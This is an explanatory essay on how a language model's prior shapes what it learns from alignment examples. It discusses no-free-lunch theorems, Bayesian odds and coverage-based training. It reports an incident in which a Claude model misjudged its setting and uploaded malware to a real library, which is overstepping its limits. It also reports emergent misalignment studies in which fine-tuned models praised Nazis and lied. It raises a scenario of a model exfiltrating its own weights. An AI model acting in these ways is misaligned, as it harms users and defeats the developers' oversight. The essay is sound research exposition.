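# Whether training examples are themselves interpreted through a model's inductive bias

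## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its developers shape its behavior mostly by training it on examples. Alignment is the part of that work meant to make the model act as its developers intend, for instance by helping with ordinary requests and refusing dangerous ones. Examples serve this purpose only if the model learns what its developers intended from them. What it learns depends on both the examples and the tendencies it had before training on them.

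Take one training example. A user says that he wants to steal a jacket from a shop and asks for a plan, and the assistant declines. The developer who puts this exchange into a training set has some rule in mind, but the exchange does not contain the rule. A model could learn at least three things from it:

- refuse to help with crimes;
- refuse prompts that mention stealing;
- be a cautious character, the kind who keeps away from anything that might end badly.

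Each of these is a *reading* of the dataset, which is a list of pairs (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is the desired response. A reading is any rule or disposition that would produce y for every x on the list. The three readings produce the same response about the jacket but different responses to many other prompts.

| Prompt | Refuse crimes | Refuse mentions of stealing | Be cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
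| Plan the theft of a jacket (in the training set) | declines | declines | declines |
| Explain how a baseball runner steals second base | helps | declines | helps |
| Write a fake invoice for a tax deduction | declines | helps | declines |
| Say how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day | helps | helps | probably declines |

Suppose the developer adds the baseball question to the training set with a helpful answer. The model can no longer fit the data by refusing every mention of stealing. The baseball question is a *separating example*, a training example on which two readings give different answers. It doesn't separate refusing to help with crimes from being cautious. The developer would need something like the ibuprofen question for that. Developers can keep adding such examples, but no finite list excludes every unwanted reading.

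### Pretraining and fine-tuning

In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, including books, news articles, computer code and conversations on web forums. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that accurate prediction is demanding. The network needs the procedure for multiplying to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, and it needs some model of what each character believes and wants to continue a story about two former colleagues who want the same job. After pretraining, the network can already serve as a rudimentary assistant if someone formats the input as a dialogue and lets it complete the assistant's side.

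*Fine-tuning* means training the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset the developer has chosen. The dataset may consist of demonstrations, such as the jacket request with the refusal written out. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the demonstrated response more probable after that prompt.

In *reinforcement learning*, the developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring responses, which may be a human rater, another model or an automatic test. The model produces its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The model's earlier inclinations therefore also determine which responses it tries, so a model that never declines the jacket request gets no score for declining it.

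### Inductive bias, and where it comes from

All three readings agree with the data, so something other than that agreement must determine which one the model ends up with. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this bias, which he defined as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training instances. Gordon and desJardins quoted him in a 1995 survey but widened the term to include consistency. Mitchell's narrower sense is more useful for this question because it separates what the data determine from what they leave open. *Inductive bias* therefore means everything other than agreement with the training data that leads a learner to one generalization rather than another.

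For a language model at the start of fine-tuning, inductive bias has two sources. The first, *built-in bias*, comes from the architecture (the network's layout), the initialization (its starting weights) and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Gordon and desJardins divided bias into representational and procedural kinds, which are roughly what a learner can express and how it searches among those possibilities. A network has both kinds before it processes any data. A network that learns chess or Go from scratch by reinforcement learning, without human games, has only built-in bias.

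The *acquired prior* is the part of the inductive bias at fine-tuning that the model learned in earlier training, chiefly pretraining. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, isolated it in an experiment. They took untrained networks the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and pretrained them on artificial languages, each with a single formal structural principle. They then fine-tuned each network on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque and measured how well it predicted the text. They treated the artificial pretraining as the inductive bias, and changing the artificial language changed how learnable the human language was. An older study of the language model RoBERTa, *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), also found that pretraining can instill helpful inductive biases, though the models of the time needed abundant data for this.

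The acquired prior also came from data. Contrasting "the data" with "the prior" therefore means comparing the fine-tuning data with everything that came before it, most of which was also data. The remaining differences are practical. The fine-tuning set is small and the developer selected it for a purpose, whereas the pretraining corpus is enormous and people wrote most of its text for other reasons. Developers can also change the prior by changing the corpus. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, who gave descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems extra weight in pretraining and obtained assistants that behaved correspondingly better or worse.

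Prior and data also interact, and researchers can partly measure how. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that two things predict how much an input feature influences a fine-tuned model's decisions: how easily the feature can be extracted from the model after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to reinforcement learning. In the jacket example, this suggests that a model that detects the word easily but represents the concept of crime poorly is at serious risk of refusing every mention of stealing. The risk is lower if the model also represents the concept of crime well.

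A model's inductive bias also depends on how the model receives information. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt, which leaves the weights fixed, or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly from the prompt, though with exceptions. Results about prompting therefore need to be checked before they are applied to fine-tuning.

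Marks and colleagues offer one account of what the acquired prior contains, the *persona selection model*. They propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people, and both real and fictional AI systems. Fine-tuning then refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the network produces when a user chats with it. To predict what an example (x, y) will teach, they ask what sort of character would say y in response to x, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. The jacket refusal would then shift the Assistant toward law-abiding and timid characters more than toward a keyword filter, since few characters in books or forums resemble one. They also think deep learning probably favors reusing mechanisms that a network already has, a built-in bias that would help explain why the acquired prior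 has so much influence. A stricter version treats fine-tuning as probabilistic conditioning, in which the network maintains a distribution over hypotheses about who is speaking, and each example raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers that of the others. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong for the evidence. For instance, small pretrained models appear to learn to solve hard chess puzzles during fine-tuning, whereas conditioning could only bring out abilities they already had. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior personas explain.

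### Coverage and generalization

*Coverage-based alignment* is training on explicit examples or rules for the situations the developer wants handled. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post of January 2026, argues for more of it. The post raises the concern that systems will learn to be helpful and harmless in small chat tasks and then face decisions with much larger stakes, and it calls for training signals for those decisions before they arise. In one scenario, a user argues persuasively that the model should copy its own weights out of the developer's control because leaving them there risks a disaster. In another, the model realizes that it could influence the people around it to run the world in ways that almost everyone would prefer.

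He illustrates the reasoning with forks, which his old laboratory trained a network to recognize. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably manage one with four. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further from anything in the training set. Wider training coverage reduces such distances but does not eliminate them. He presents it as a way to improve generalization and does not suggest that it could replace generalization. He adds in a footnote that a network always generalizes correctly by its own internal standards, so "misgeneralization" only describes a mismatch with what people hoped for.

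The fork example also shows that "covered" is ambiguous. A *covered case* is a situation that the training data contain, either as the identical input or only as an input of the same kind. The theft of a jacket is in the training set word for word, and the theft of a bicycle is presumably the same kind of case. Taking a neighbor's ladder without asking may or may not be, depending partly on the model's inductive bias.

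*Generalization-based alignment* is training a model on principles, on character or on a limited set of cases, and relying on the model to extend them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made the best-documented choice between the two approaches. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values and behavior it wants from Claude, which gives the reasons for that choice at some length.

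Askell and colleagues compare two ways to guide a model's behavior, clear rules and good judgment. They say rules are more transparent and predictable up front, make violations easier to identify, don't require trusting the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to manipulate the model into behaving badly. But rules can't cover every situation, and they lead to poor outcomes when a model applies them rigidly where they no longer serve their goal. A model using judgment can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations, but with some loss of "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Askell and colleagues would therefore use rules where errors are severe enough to make those qualities critical, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Elsewhere they generally prefer judgment.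 They also keep a few absolute prohibitions, called "hard constraints", including one on serious help with a bioweapons attack.

They give two reasons for the preference. The first is that people trust experienced professionals to exercise judgment without a checklist, and Askell and colleagues regard Claude as capable enough for similar treatment. The second bears directly on how models interpret examples. As they understand it, training Claude even on quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on its understanding of what it is. Suppose Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even in the unusual cases where this didn't help the person. The model might then take the rule as information about its own character and generalize to "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about the needs of the person it is talking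 to.

A *side effect* is an unintended change of this sort outside the domain of the training data. The referral case is hypothetical, and the constitution reports no experiment behind it. But researchers have produced a similar, severe effect called *emergent misalignment*, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. One remedy is the *inoculation prompt*, text added during training that requests or excuses an unwanted behavior, so that the model is less likely to show it when the text is absent.

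The distinction between rules and judgment does not correspond exactly to the one between coverage and generalization. A rule describes the cases it covers, but the model still has to recognize them. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) recounts an incident in which Mythos 5, an advanced Claude model, wrongly concluded that it was dealing only with a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. The Gazette calls this arguably a violation of a hard constraint. A single incident proves little about training, but this one shows how a model can violate an explicit prohibition by misjudging its situation, without disagreeing with the prohibition.

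Generalization-based alignment also uses examples. Anthropic explained in its post announcing the constitution that Claude itself uses the document to construct training data: conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, considers creating and grading training data a more important use of such documents than instructing the model directly. Developers who favor principles and developers who favor coverage therefore both use training examples, but they differ over which examples to include and how far they expect the model to go beyond them.

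### Two questions

A model's priors clearly influence what it does in situations unlike anything in its fine-tuning data, and generalization-based alignment explicitly relies on this. The argument examined here is that priors also affect what a model learns from the training examples themselves, because an example changes a model only through how the model interprets it. If so, coverage-based alignment relies on priors too, and the two approaches differ less than they seem to.

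Whether that is right depends first on whether priors also matter in covered cases. The argument looks weaker at first for an input identical to a training example, because once a model has fitted the data, every reading gives the same answer about the jacket. Priors could still affect how readily the model learns that answer and which side effects come with it. For inputs that are similar but not identical, the readings can disagree.

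If the dependence does extend to covered cases, a further question is whether explicit data still have any advantage in *inspectability*, which is how well people can tell from examining something what behavior it will produce. Anyone can read the jacket exchange in a few seconds, but using it to predict what the model will do about the fake invoice also requires some knowledge of the prior, which is spread across billions of weights and a corpus that no one could read in a lifetime. Askell and colleagues credit rules with predictability and transparency, and a developer who chooses coverage for those qualities needs to know how much of them remains when a model with its own inclinations interprets the data.

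## Why examples do not fix what is learned from them

Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias was part of an argument that every learner needs bias. In this argument, a learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns an answer to every possible input, and discards any that contradict a training example. Mitchell called the remaining set the *version space*. If all the remaining hypotheses give the same answer to a new input, the learner can use that answer. If they give different answers, the learner has to prefer some hypotheses to others, and the data can't determine which because every remaining hypothesis fits the data perfectly.

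A learner that tries to avoid the preference by starting with every possible hypothesis can only repeat the answers it has seen. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them as tasty or not. Suppose the learner has tried six kinds and disliked them all. Four of the 256 labelings fit these results, one for each way of labeling the two untried kinds. Two of the four make the seventh kind tasty and two don't, so the six results give the learner no basis for predicting whether it will like the seventh.

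Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that fit a learner's observations in the general case. If there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has observed the answers to m inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. For any unobserved input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible answer. A Bayesian who starts with all functions equally likely therefore still assigns probability 1/k to each answer for an unobserved input, however much data comes in.

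No practical learner is like this. One hypothesis that fits the jacket refusal is that the model declines only that request and helps with every other crime. Nobody expects a language model to learn this, because its inductive bias favors other hypotheses.

### Simplicity, and the words used to measure it

A preference for simple hypotheses does not fully determine what is learned from examples, as a puzzle from Ebtekar and colleagues shows. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 at 4, 8 at 8, and 11 at 11. What does it return at 0? About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, with some 15 quintillion for each possible answer. Most people would guess f(x) = x and answer 0. But the remainder of x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 after dividing by 19 also fits, and its value at 0 is 9.

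Statisticians often recommend choosing from a small class of hypotheses because it is less likely to contain one that fits by luck. Here there are 361 functions of the form ax + b, but there are also 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, including the cubic. The second class looks contrived, and the reader is probably right to distrust it, but the three data points don't justify that distrust. Preferring low powers of x isn't a safe general rule either, because it does badly on functions that are simple in a different way, such as the one that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten.

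The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a sharper form of the problem in the 1950s. Suppose that every emerald examined before some future time t is green. Goodman called an object *grue* if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald in the record is then both green and grue, so the record supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". Yet the two hypotheses make different predictions about the first emerald examined after t.

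The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that whether "grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a time depends on the language one starts with. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker it is the definition of "green" that mentions a time. The two languages are symmetrical in syntax and semantics. Goodman's solution was that people favor "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that they have used it in far more predictions in the past.

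Entrenchment resembles an acquired prior. A pretrained language model has predicted a lot of text in which the concept of a crime was useful, so it probably learns a rule about crimes more easily than one that needs an unfamiliar combination of concepts. This helps developers, whose own concepts are mostly entrenched too. It also suggests that grue-like readings deserve more attention when they rely on distinctions the model already makes. A model is unlikely to learn "decline to help with crimes until a certain date", but "decline to help with crimes in a chat" is more plausible because conversations look very different from computer logs and a pretrained model already distinguishes them.

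Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke asked what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition, and argued that neither her past answers nor her dispositions supply one. The alignment argument depends only on his starting point, that a finite list of answers fits more than one rule. The puzzle also applies to developers. A developer who wants the model to refuse harmful requests has considered only a finite number of requests, and may have no settled view about the neighbor's ladder.

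### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

The counting argument belongs to the *no-free-lunch theorems*, a family of results from the 1990s that David Wolpert did most to establish. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a small example in which someone predicts each morning, from the record of earlier days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every method has an error rate of one half, even the method of always predicting the opposite of what has happened so far.

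This proves that no learner is better than any other only if all eight histories are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who pointed out that such a uniform distribution describes a universe in which learning is impossible. All methods therefore do equally badly there.

Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the important result is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it will meet. He treats the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and denies that the theorems recommend it. To justify a particular algorithm, one would therefore have to argue that the real world departs from uniformity in the direction the algorithm favors, not just that it isn't uniform. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, in which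 researchers test several algorithms on data held back from training and choose the best. When wins and losses are weighted by size, anti-cross-validation, which means choosing the worst, wins as often as cross-validation over all possible target functions. Every scientist would still choose cross-validation, and Wolpert infers that scientists share an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to express mathematically.

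Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. They see no reason to accept a probability distribution over all possible learning situations, let alone a uniform one, and they defend a weaker statement that doesn't require one. For any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it performs badly and another such algorithm performs well. This is enough for the argument about alignment, because a learner has to favor some generalizations, and doing so will make it perform badly in some situations where a different learner would have succeeded.

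How much this matters in practice depends on how much real problems have in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they have a lot in common, because they disproportionately produce data of low complexity, meaning roughly that a short program could generate it. Neural networks share this bias. In the paper's experiments, even language models with random weights were more likely to generate low-complexity sequences. The bias is therefore generally useful, but it doesn't guarantee the right reading of a safety dataset. A program that refuses every prompt containing the word "steal" can be very short, probably much shorter than one that refuses to help with crimes. A bias toward simplicity could therefore favor the wrong rule, unless pretraining has already supplied the concept of a crime.

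Ebtekar and colleagues show that appealing to earlier learning does not solve the problem, because complete solutions to any number of earlier problems are logically compatible with every possible answer to the next one. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes a fixed function and survives a day only if it gives the right answer to that day's input. After three days, every survivor has given three right answers. But if the original population was a uniform sample of all possible functions, the survival rate on the fourth day is no better than chance, so some bias has to come before any experience.

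This is a serious result for the justification of induction, but developers can mostly set it aside. They need to find out which readings their own model favors, which they can investigate by experiment, and they don't have to prove that the model's prior suits the universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue similarly that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions, and that we should judge these algorithms relative to the chosen model. Fine-tuning fits this description fairly well. It takes a dataset and a pretrained network, and we can't say what the dataset will teach without specifying the network.

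### Priors and evidence as odds

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how much a prior matters. For two readings, A and B, it takes this form:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B before the data come in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed example if A is correct, divided by its probability if B is correct. For several independent examples, the likelihood ratios multiply.

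Take a dataset of refusals with two readings. Reading A is to refuse harmful requests. Reading B is to refuse requests that contain weapon words, such as "gun" or "bomb". Suppose that the model's prior favors B by nine to one, so that the odds of A against B start at 1:9. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

The developer trains on ten thousand examples in which a user names a weapon, asks for help with an attack and gets a refusal. Both readings give each refusal the same probability, say 0.95. Each example therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.95 = 1, so multiplying the odds by all ten thousand ratios leaves them at 1:9.

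The developer then adds one separating example. A user asks, without using a weapon word, how to poison a neighbor's dog, and the assistant refuses. The refusal has a probability of 0.95 on reading A and 0.05 on reading B, so it multiplies the odds for A by 19, to 19:9. If there are no other candidates, A now has a probability of 68%. In a second separating example, a user asks what "jump the gun" means and the assistant explains. If the explanation also has probabilities of 0.95 on A and 0.05 on B, the odds rise to 361:9, or 98% for A.

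A few separating examples can outweigh even a very unfavorable prior. If the odds of A start at one to a million, four separating examples raise the probability of A to only about 12%, but a fifth raises it to about 71%, because 19⁵ is roughly 2.5 million. Odds of one to a trillion take ten examples. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against A, but it also depends on how sharply the examples separate the readings. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.95 and 0.05, overcoming odds of one to a million would take 35 examples.

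No amount of evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths uses curve fitting to show how data can and can't make up for a learner's starting point. He generated noisy points from a quadratic curve and fitted straight lines, quadratics and eighth-degree polynomials to them. With ten points, the eighth-degree polynomials followed the noise and varied enormously from one sample to the next, while the quadratics did well. With a hundred points, the two differed little in how much they varied. Straight lines can't match a quadratic however many points one collects. But Griffiths drew all his points from a single range of x, and fitted curves that nearly coincide within that range can still diverge outside it.

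Refusals have the same problem. Let reading C be to refuse harmful requests in a chat but carry them out when the model has tools it can operate, such as an email account or a command line. Suppose C starts out as probable as A. All the training examples are chats, so each example is equally probable under A and C.

| Chat examples that separate A from B | A : B : C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
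| 0 | 1 : 9 : 1 | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 1 | 19 : 9 : 19 | 40% | 19% | 40% |
| 2 | 361 : 9 : 361 | 49% | 1% | 49% |
| 5 | 2,476,099 : 9 : 2,476,099 | 50% | under 0.001% | 50% |

A developer who has considered only A and B will calculate a 98% probability for A after two examples, when the correct figure is 49%. More such chat examples can eliminate B but can never raise A above 50%. A single example in which the assistant has an email account and refuses to send a threat would distinguish A from C. In practice, safety data drawn from chats has failed when models had tools.

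A few examples can be enough to overcome a model's poor prior, but they only rule out the wrong lessons that someone thought to distinguish from the intended one. This supports coverage-based alignment where developers know which wrong lesson to fear. It also means that the size of a dataset is weak evidence of what a model will learn from it.

The ten thousand agreeing examples left the odds unchanged only because A and B gave each refusal exactly the same probability. If B had given each one 0.94 instead of 0.95, the small differences would have multiplied to a factor of about 10⁴⁶ in favor of A, enough to outweigh any reasonable prior. Real responses are passages of text, so such differences are likely, which helps the developer. For example, a refusal that mentions who might get hurt is more probable from a speaker who cares about harm than from one who is filtering words. So an example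 can separate two readings through the wording of its answer, even when both readings call for a refusal.

### Where training departs from Bayesian updating

A network has one set of weights rather than a list of readings with a probability for each, and the optimizer changes those weights in small steps to reduce the error on the current examples. The ten thousand agreeing examples can therefore favor one reading, which they don't do in the formula. They strengthen whatever mechanism currently produces the refusals, and if weapon words are easy for the network to detect, that mechanism may amount to reading B. Once the refusals are almost certain, the error is close to zero and there is little pressure to develop a better mechanism. Consistent with this, Lovering and colleagues found that a feature has more influence when it is easier to extract.

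In Bayesian terms, a copy of an example that the learner has already taken into account adds nothing, but developers often pass the same dataset through training several times, and every pass changes the weights again. The outcome can also depend on the order of the examples, the step size and when training stops, none of which appears in Bayes' rule.

The network also need not learn just one reading. It could behave like A on some prompts and like B on others. It could also keep B and memorize the separating examples as exceptions, so that it refuses requests with weapon words and the one request about the dog. This patched version of B fits the data perfectly, and only new examples of harm without weapon words will count against it, not more copies of the dog example. Reinforcement learning departs further from the formula, because the formula has no term for a score.

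Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of Bayesian inference that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Even if that holds for prediction over an enormous corpus, a model could still depart substantially from the ideal over a few thousand fine-tuning examples. The odds calculation is much more reliable for identifying which examples could bear on which rival hypotheses than for predicting how many examples a real model will need.

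The calculation also treats readings as rules, whereas a learner might generalize by resemblance to particular examples. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) designed a way to distinguish these two kinds of learning in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. A *rule-based* learner classifies an item using as few features as it needs. An *exemplar-based* learner compares the item with remembered ones on all their features. In their illustration, the learner has to call objects with different colors and shapes either "dax" or "fep". The correct rule is that green objects are daxes and purple objects are feps. After training, the learner has to name a green circle.

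| Condition | Training examples | What a learner calls the green circle |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | depends on whether it favors color or shape |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax, whether it uses rules or exemplars |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax if it uses rules, a toss-up if it uses exemplars |

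Accuracy minus 0.5 in the cue-conflict condition measures whether a learner favors one feature over the other. People tend to go by shape in this condition and say "fep". The difference in accuracy between the zero-shot and partial-exposure conditions measures how exemplar-based the learner is.

Partial exposure adds only one example to cue conflict, a purple diamond that is a fep. Without it, "diamonds are daxes" fits the data as well as "green things are daxes" does. The purple diamond rules out the rule about shape, so a rule-based learner concludes that color decides the name. But the purple diamond shares neither color nor shape with the green circle, so it doesn't affect how an exemplar-based learner names the circle.

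In 2021, Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks favored some features over others and generalized by exemplars rather than rules. This may not hold for current language models, which start fine-tuning with far more concepts. If it does hold in part, developers will need examples that separate correlated features across many combinations, such as harm with and without weapon words in both chats and tool use. Rule-based learning would require fewer examples, but Dasgupta and colleagues note that a learner that applies one rule everywhere can overgeneralize when the data include many rare exceptions.

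### When the exact input was in the training data

Every interpretation that fits the training data gives the same answer on the training examples themselves, and training can make a large network fit almost anything. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) describes the *interpolation regime*, in which a model has enough parameters to fit its training data almost perfectly. In the best-known demonstration, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned them even though no useful prior favors random labels. A developer who wants the model to decline the jacket request, worded exactly as it was in training, can train the model until it does, whatever it tended to do before.

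Suppose that the training data contain every possible input with the right response, and that the model fits all of them. The model then never has to generalize, because it can't meet a new input. In Ebtekar and colleagues' count, m equals n, so only k⁰ = 1 function fits the data. Alignment researchers have used this idealization to separate two sources of failure. Developers may specify the wrong behavior, or the model may generalize incorrectly from examples of the right behavior.

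The idealization requires every input to appear in the data and to have a single right response. A very large amount of data doesn't guarantee the first condition, since infinitely many chats would still contain no tool use. Many inputs also fail the second. For example, a driver who has locked himself out and a car thief could ask in identical words how to open a car door without the key. If the data contain both cases with different responses, the model has to strike a balance, and the best balance depends on how often each kind of person asks. A different mix of users after release would make that balance wrong, even though the question appeared in training many times. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the underlying statistical point that when the same input can have different labels, the learner still faces an estimation problem for inputs it has already seen.

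Reizinger and colleagues show how even unlimited data can leave a language model's behavior undetermined. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. These strings follow two rules, that the numbers of a's and b's match and that no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model openings that broke the second rule, such as abaa, and checked whether its completions still made the numbers match, as adding bb would here.

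No number of grammatical strings could determine what the model should do here. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model is from the source of its data, is the sum over all strings x of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is the string's probability in the data and q(x) is its probability under the model. A string that never occurs in the data has p(x) = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum, whatever the model does with it. Reizinger and colleagues call the behavior *non-identifiable* because models with zero divergence can differ in it. Their trained transformers followed the first rule in 43.7% of these cases, averaged over 20 runs, compared with none before training, and they attribute this to inductive bias. They also trained two further models with an extra training signal, one from helpful data and the other from poisoned data. All three kinds of model reached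 the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings, but their success rates on the broken openings differed widely.

Giving every string some small probability doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a certain kind of request makes up a millionth of the data, and the model gives the right response to it a probability of 1% instead of nearly 100%. This adds about 0.000001 × ln 100, or 0.0000046, to the average loss, which is too little to notice. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given a model with this ability, they construct another that has an arbitrarily small divergence from it but fails on sufficiently long prompts. A model can therefore get a case wrong even when that case is in the training distribution, so a developer who relies on exact coverage has to check that the model learned the rare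 examples.

Two networks with different weights can behave identically on every input and still behave differently after developers fine-tune them on the same data. If this happens in practice, even complete knowledge of a model's behavior before fine-tuning wouldn't be enough to fully predict how it will interpret the new examples.

### Inputs of the same kind

Identical inputs are also rarer than they seem. Language models process text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, prompts of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if only one in 10⁶⁰ made sense, 10³⁴ sensible prompts would remain, and a trillion training examples would cover one in 10²² of those. This calculation somewhat overstates how rare repeated inputs are, because people often ask the same short questions. But a deployed model's input also includes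 the earlier conversation, the operator's instructions, and often documents or descriptions of tools. So the network's input can be new even when the jacket request matches a training example word for word.

This affects how one should measure a learner's success. Most learning theory averages error over all inputs, including those in the training set, while Wolpert counts only the inputs outside it. He argues that the difference matters even when the training set is a tiny part of all possible inputs, because a guarantee about average error over all inputs doesn't become a guarantee about unseen ones without an assumption about which problems the learner will face. Language models in use mostly receive unseen inputs, so his measure is closer to what developers care about.

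Coverage in the looser sense needs only examples of the same kind, but deciding what counts as the same kind requires a measure of similarity. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved what he called the theorem of the ugly duckling, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald list as a precursor of the no-free-lunch results. Four prompts are enough to illustrate it: the jacket theft, stealing second base, the fake invoice and the ibuprofen dose. If every subset of the four counts as a property, there are 2⁴ = 16 properties, and every pair of prompts shares exactly four of them. The jacket request resembles the invoice request more than the baseball question only if some properties, such as being a crime, carry more weight than others, and a learner's weighting of properties is part of its inductive bias.

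A model's behavior is more predictable in cases its training examples cover than in new ones. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and in many ordinary cases they seem to weigh the properties of a situation as people do. For example, a model trained to refuse help with stealing jackets, coats and phones will very likely also refuse to plan the theft of a bicycle. There is less reason to expect this match when two situations look alike to a developer but belong to very different kinds of text, as may be true of a threat typed in a chat and a threat sent through an email tool.

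The claim that priors determine behavior even in covered cases fails when an input is identical to a training example, context included, and the model has learned its one right response. The prior can then affect how much training the model needed and what else changed along the way, but not the answer. An example still affects responses to any other input only through the learner's bias, and most of what developers call coverage depends on this effect. The degree of dependence varies widely, and developers can reduce it by adding examples that distinguish the intended interpretation from each rival they have identified. Showing that coverage-based alignment relies on priors as heavily as generalization-based alignment does would require evidence about real models.

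## Experiments that keep the answers and change the surrounding text

In several experiments on real models, researchers kept the answers in a dataset the same, or nearly the same, and changed the text around them. They fine-tuned copies of one model on the different versions, then compared the copies on questions unrelated to the training data. If the meaning of an answer didn't depend on the surrounding text, the copies would behave much alike.

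Changing the prompt changes the training example, so some of the difference in results may reflect different data. But none of the versions contains answers to the unrelated test questions, so the model has to supply whatever connects the training data to its behavior on those questions.

### Insecure code with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 with an experiment of this kind. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes its three datasets. In the main one, users ask for help with Python and the assistant replies with code containing security flaws that the users didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. The educational version keeps the assistant's replies but rewrites the requests so that users explicitly ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on secure coding. The third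 dataset pairs the original requests with secure code.

| Dataset | What users ask for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | ordinary code | insecure code, without warning | 20% of answers (GPT-4o) |
| Educational | insecure code for a legitimate purpose | the same insecure code | none found |
| Secure | ordinary code | secure code | none found |

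To measure broad misalignment, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", sampled many answers to each, and had another model grade them. After fine-tuning on the insecure dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, later built a variant of the dataset with 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 secure ones.

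Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational requests prevent misalignment because they give a non-malicious reason for the insecure code. Suppose, for illustration, that a malicious assistant would answer an ordinary request with insecure code 50% of the time and a helpful assistant 1% of the time. By the odds formula, each example of insecure code then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user asks for insecure code, both assistants would probably write it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

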